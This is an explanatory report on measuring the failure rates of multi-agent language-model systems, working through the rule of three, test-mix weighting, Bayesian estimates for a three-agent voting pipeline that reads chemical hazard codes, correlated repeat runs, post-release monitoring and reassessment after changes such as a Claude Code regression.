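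The customer-service results come from only 26 tasks, and the newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer current. Consistency may be improving faster now. On the 16-answer measure used by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 74%, though on much simpler tasks.

Other proposals also test agents repeatedly. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines repeated runs with task variations and injected faults. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions in ten runs of one task, and inconsistency predicted failure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found in 23,392 runs that reliability fell faster than linearly as tasks became more complex. Developers should report results for short and long tasks separately because an average hides the difference.

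### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share q of requests, and a developer runs n independent tests drawn from the operational profile. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". To claim at most one failure in a thousand requests, a developer needs about 3,000 clean tests. If some tests fail, the same claim needs more of them:

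| Claimed failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | about 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

A system that meets the claim can still fail the test. One that fails on average once in 3,000 requests has only a 37% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 1 in 30,000, far lower than the rate the developer wants to prove.

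The developer must also choose the number of tests in advance. A developer who restarts the count after each failure, without changing the system, will eventually get 3,000 clean tests in a row from a system that fails more often than claimed. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to conversations with agents. If 150 conversations in a row bring up no new kind of situation, a new kind should appear in fewer than 2% of future conversations. According to the paper, the 95% level becomes approximate when a developer applies the rule after every conversation, and the count must start again when the mix of tasks changes.

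A clean record is also only as good as the method used to detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises readers who see "no adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader notices only half of a system's failures, 3,000 clean tests support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.

The mix of test requests should also match real use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, state that the number of tests for each class of request should be proportional to how often that class occurs, and derive a bound for cases where it isn't. Suppose polymers make up 5% of 3,000 clean tests but 20% of real requests. The tests include only 150 polymers, so the failure rate on polymers could be as high as 3/150, or 2%. The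 system could then fail on 0.4% of real requests, four times the 0.1% limit that would apply if the mix matched.

Testing a whole system thousands of times may be impractical. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, derive a bound from failure-free tests of a system's components instead. In the simplest case, the agents work in sequence and each one passes n independent tests. If their failure probabilities are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the chance that all the tests are clean is

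((1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃))ⁿ

If the agents fail independently, the product inside the outer brackets is the reliability of the sequence, so the bound for the whole system is again about 3/n. Testing three agents 3,000 times each without a failure therefore supports the same bound as testing the whole system 3,000 times without a failure. This holds only if each agent's test inputs resemble what the other agents send it in practice, including their mistakes.

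Developers often use test results to choose a setting, such as how confident an agent must be before its answer goes out without human review. They can't then use the same results to support a claim about the system's reliability, because they picked the setting that happened to look best on those tests. *READY or Not* (2026) chooses the confidence threshold on one set of cases, keeps it fixed, and uses 375 other cases to calculate a lower bound on the accuracy of the answers the system accepts. If the system accepted 200 of the 375 answers and all 200 were right, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that at least 98.5% of accepted answers are right.

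### From three agents to one system

Tunctürk and colleagues combine these inputs in an estimate for the voting stage of the chemical pipeline. They first give a weight of 20% to requests about substances with one hazard statement and 80% to requests about substances with two or more. They assumed these weights because they had no usage log.

With a log, they would calculate a range for each weight. If m of M logged requests belong to a class, its weight lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s controls how cautious the estimate is. With s = 2, a log with 8 harder substances out of 10 gives a range of 67% to 83%, and a log with 800 out of 1,000 gives 79.8% to 80.0%. In practice, the system would also need to classify requests before the answers are known. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest using molecular size as a stand-in for the number of hazard statements.

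The researchers next estimated each agent's failure probability in each class. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, an assumption about the failure rate before any tests, and updates it with the results. After 0 failures in 70 runs, for example, a prior worth one imaginary failure and one imaginary success gives 1/72, or 1.4%. Other reasonable priors give other answers, so they tried 32 and reported the range. For GPT-5-mini on the harder substances, the estimates ran from 0.03% to 2.6%. This range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, but it leaves out the uncertainty from testing only a small sample.

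The third step is the vote. Tunctürk and colleagues count the vote as failed if at least two agents fail, although the real voter compares the answers one H-code at a time. If one agent misses H225 and another misses H319, each code still gets two votes and the list is correct, so the calculation is slightly pessimistic. They also give the voting program its own failure probability v. If Φ is the probability that at least two agents fail, the stage fails with probability

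v + (1 − v)Φ

The method also has a term for shared causes, the beta factor, which the main estimate sets to zero. At the upper end of the ranges, the three agents' probabilities of failing on harder substances are 0.026, 0.129 and 0.437. The formula for three unequal agents then gives Φ = 0.068, and with v = 0.001 the stage's failure probability is 0.069. The same calculation gives 0.034 for the easier substances.

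The last step weights the classes, which gives 0.2 × 0.034 + 0.8 × 0.069, or about 0.062. Repeating everything with the lower ends gives 0.036. These are the results for each agent and for the vote:

| | Failures on harder substances | Estimated failure probability | Chance that ten requests all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 runs | 0.05% to 3.6% | 69% to 99.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 runs | 8.2% to 12.6% | 26% to 42% |
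| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 runs | 34% to 38% | 1% to 2% |
| Vote, calculated from the agents | | 3.6% to 6.2% | 53% to 70% |
| Vote, as observed | 1 of 70 runs | 1.2% to 5.0% | 60% to 89% |

Voting was clearly better than either of the weaker agents but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. The calculated range for the vote overlaps the observed range. Because both come from the same runs, the overlap checks the method's consistency but not its ability to predict new results.

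These figures cover only the stage that reads the page, because the researchers gave the agents saved pages. If the research agent opened the wrong page for 5% of substances, the failure probability would rise to about 8–11%.

### When the voting rule fails

The stage's failure rate depends heavily on v, the share of requests on which the voter fails. If v is 1%, the stage fails on 4.4% to about 7% of requests. At 5%, the range is 8.3% to 10.8%, and the vote loses most of its advantage over Gemini-2.5-Flash alone. At 10%, the range is 13.1% to 15.5%, and the developer would do better to use Gemini-2.5-Flash without a vote.

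In Tunctürk and colleagues' study, the vote masked 36 of the agents' 37 errors. It failed in the remaining case, which involved acetone, because of its fallback rule. A server error had stopped Gemini-2.5-Flash from answering, and with two agents left, the rule kept only the codes that both reported. The vote therefore dropped a code that one of them had missed.

Under this fallback, the list is wrong if either remaining agent misses a code. If GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B remain, the stage fails on about 43% of harder runs, the same as Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone. Using GPT-5-mini's answer whenever a call is lost would have avoided the failure. The calculation had left out the fallback. Developers should therefore test a voting program with missing, late and badly formatted answers as well as with three complete ones.

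### Seventy runs or seven substances

GPT-5-mini had no failures in its 70 harder runs. If those runs were independent tests, the rule of three would put its failure rate on such substances at no more than about 4%, with 95% confidence. But the runs covered only seven substances, ten times each. If every repeat of a substance gives the same result, the developer has only seven independent tests, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35%.

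The second figure is probably close to the truth, since most of the agents' results barely varied between repeats. When Tunctürk and colleagues repeated their analysis with each substance counted once, the range for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.4–34%, and the range for the vote to 5–41%. These ranges overlap too much to tell whether the vote is better or worse than the best agent. The researchers also picked the nine substances by hand, and all are well known, so the models may have reproduced some of the codes from their training data instead of reading them.

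Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general formula. If a developer runs M tasks N times each, the variance of the average success rate is

τ²/M + w/(MN)

where τ² is the variance of the true success probability between tasks, and w is the average variance between runs of one task. More repeats shrink only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which made the result look almost three times as precise as it was.

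A developer who can do 300 runs should usually test 300 substances once each rather than 30 substances ten times each. Repeating the test a few times on some of them is enough to show whether failures are consistent or random. Milletarì and Kundu add that no number of repeats can correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

Shared memory creates a similar problem. Tunctürk and colleagues extend a method for single models by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who warn that it assumes a fresh session for every task. If agents keep a shared store, one false entry can cause errors in hundreds of later requests, so a thousand requests to one running system may amount to only a few independent tests. Starting some tests from separately built stores would help. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, instead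 include the assessor's doubt about independence in the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound when no test has failed.

### After release

Once the system is in use, the developer can replace the assumed weights with ones calculated from a log of real requests. They can then recalculate the failure rate without new tests, as long as the original tests covered every class in the log. A new class, such as the polymers in the earlier example, needs its own tests. For the chemical pipeline, better weights would help less than more tests of the agents. Letting the share of easier substances vary between 5% and 35% widened the range for the vote from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so most of the wider range came from the limited evidence about the agents.

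A program can also track how often the agents disagree, which requires no answer key. In the tests, at least one agent disagreed with the others on roughly half of the harder runs, mostly because of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A sudden rise in disagreement would suggest that one agent has become worse, perhaps because a provider has updated a model. A fall is harder to interpret, because the weak agent may have improved or the agents may have started to make the same mistakes.

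Disagreement between agents can't reveal an error they all share. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models failed one spatial question. Someone should therefore also check a random sample of finished outputs, including those on which the agents agreed. If they checked 100 outputs a week for three weeks and found no errors, this would support a claim that the error rate is at most 1%, provided the system and the mix of requests stayed the same.

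*Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) describes a way to estimate uncertainty during each run. In its system for insurance modelling, specialised agents prepare data, build models, review them and explain the results. A program converts the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own words into a calibrated confidence for each task. A network of conditional probabilities then combines these values across the workflow. This could help a reviewer choose which runs to check, but Tunctürk and colleagues point out that such methods assume the rule for combining answers never fails.

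Monitoring practice is still immature. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, according to *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review.

### Assessing again after a change

A small change can make earlier test results misleading. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that made the company's coding agent worse. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but a bug deleted it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer.

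The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product themselves. It affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour, which are common in real use but easy to leave out of a test suite. The instruction setting a word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic removed it after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. The company now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the agent's standing instructions.

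Drops of that size are hard to detect. If a change lowers the success rate from 90% to 87%, a developer needs about 1,800 separate tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

Tunctürk and colleagues propose repeating their assessment after each change to decide whether to release the new version. Adding a tool should count as a change, since it can affect what an agent sees. Because their method calculates the system's failure rate from its parts, the developer can keep the evidence for any agent that hasn't changed. If the developer replaced Qwen2.5-VL-3B with an independent agent as good as Gemini-2.5-Flash, the upper estimate for the vote on harder substances would fall from 6.9% to about 2.3%, slightly below the 2.6% for GPT-5-mini alone.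 The developer would need to test only the new agent and its handoffs, but changing something all three agents share, such as their prompt, would mean testing all of them again.

Each time developers adjust a prompt until the existing tests pass, those tests become less representative of requests the system has never seen. A new estimate of the failure rate therefore needs new test items, preferably a random sample from the latest log.
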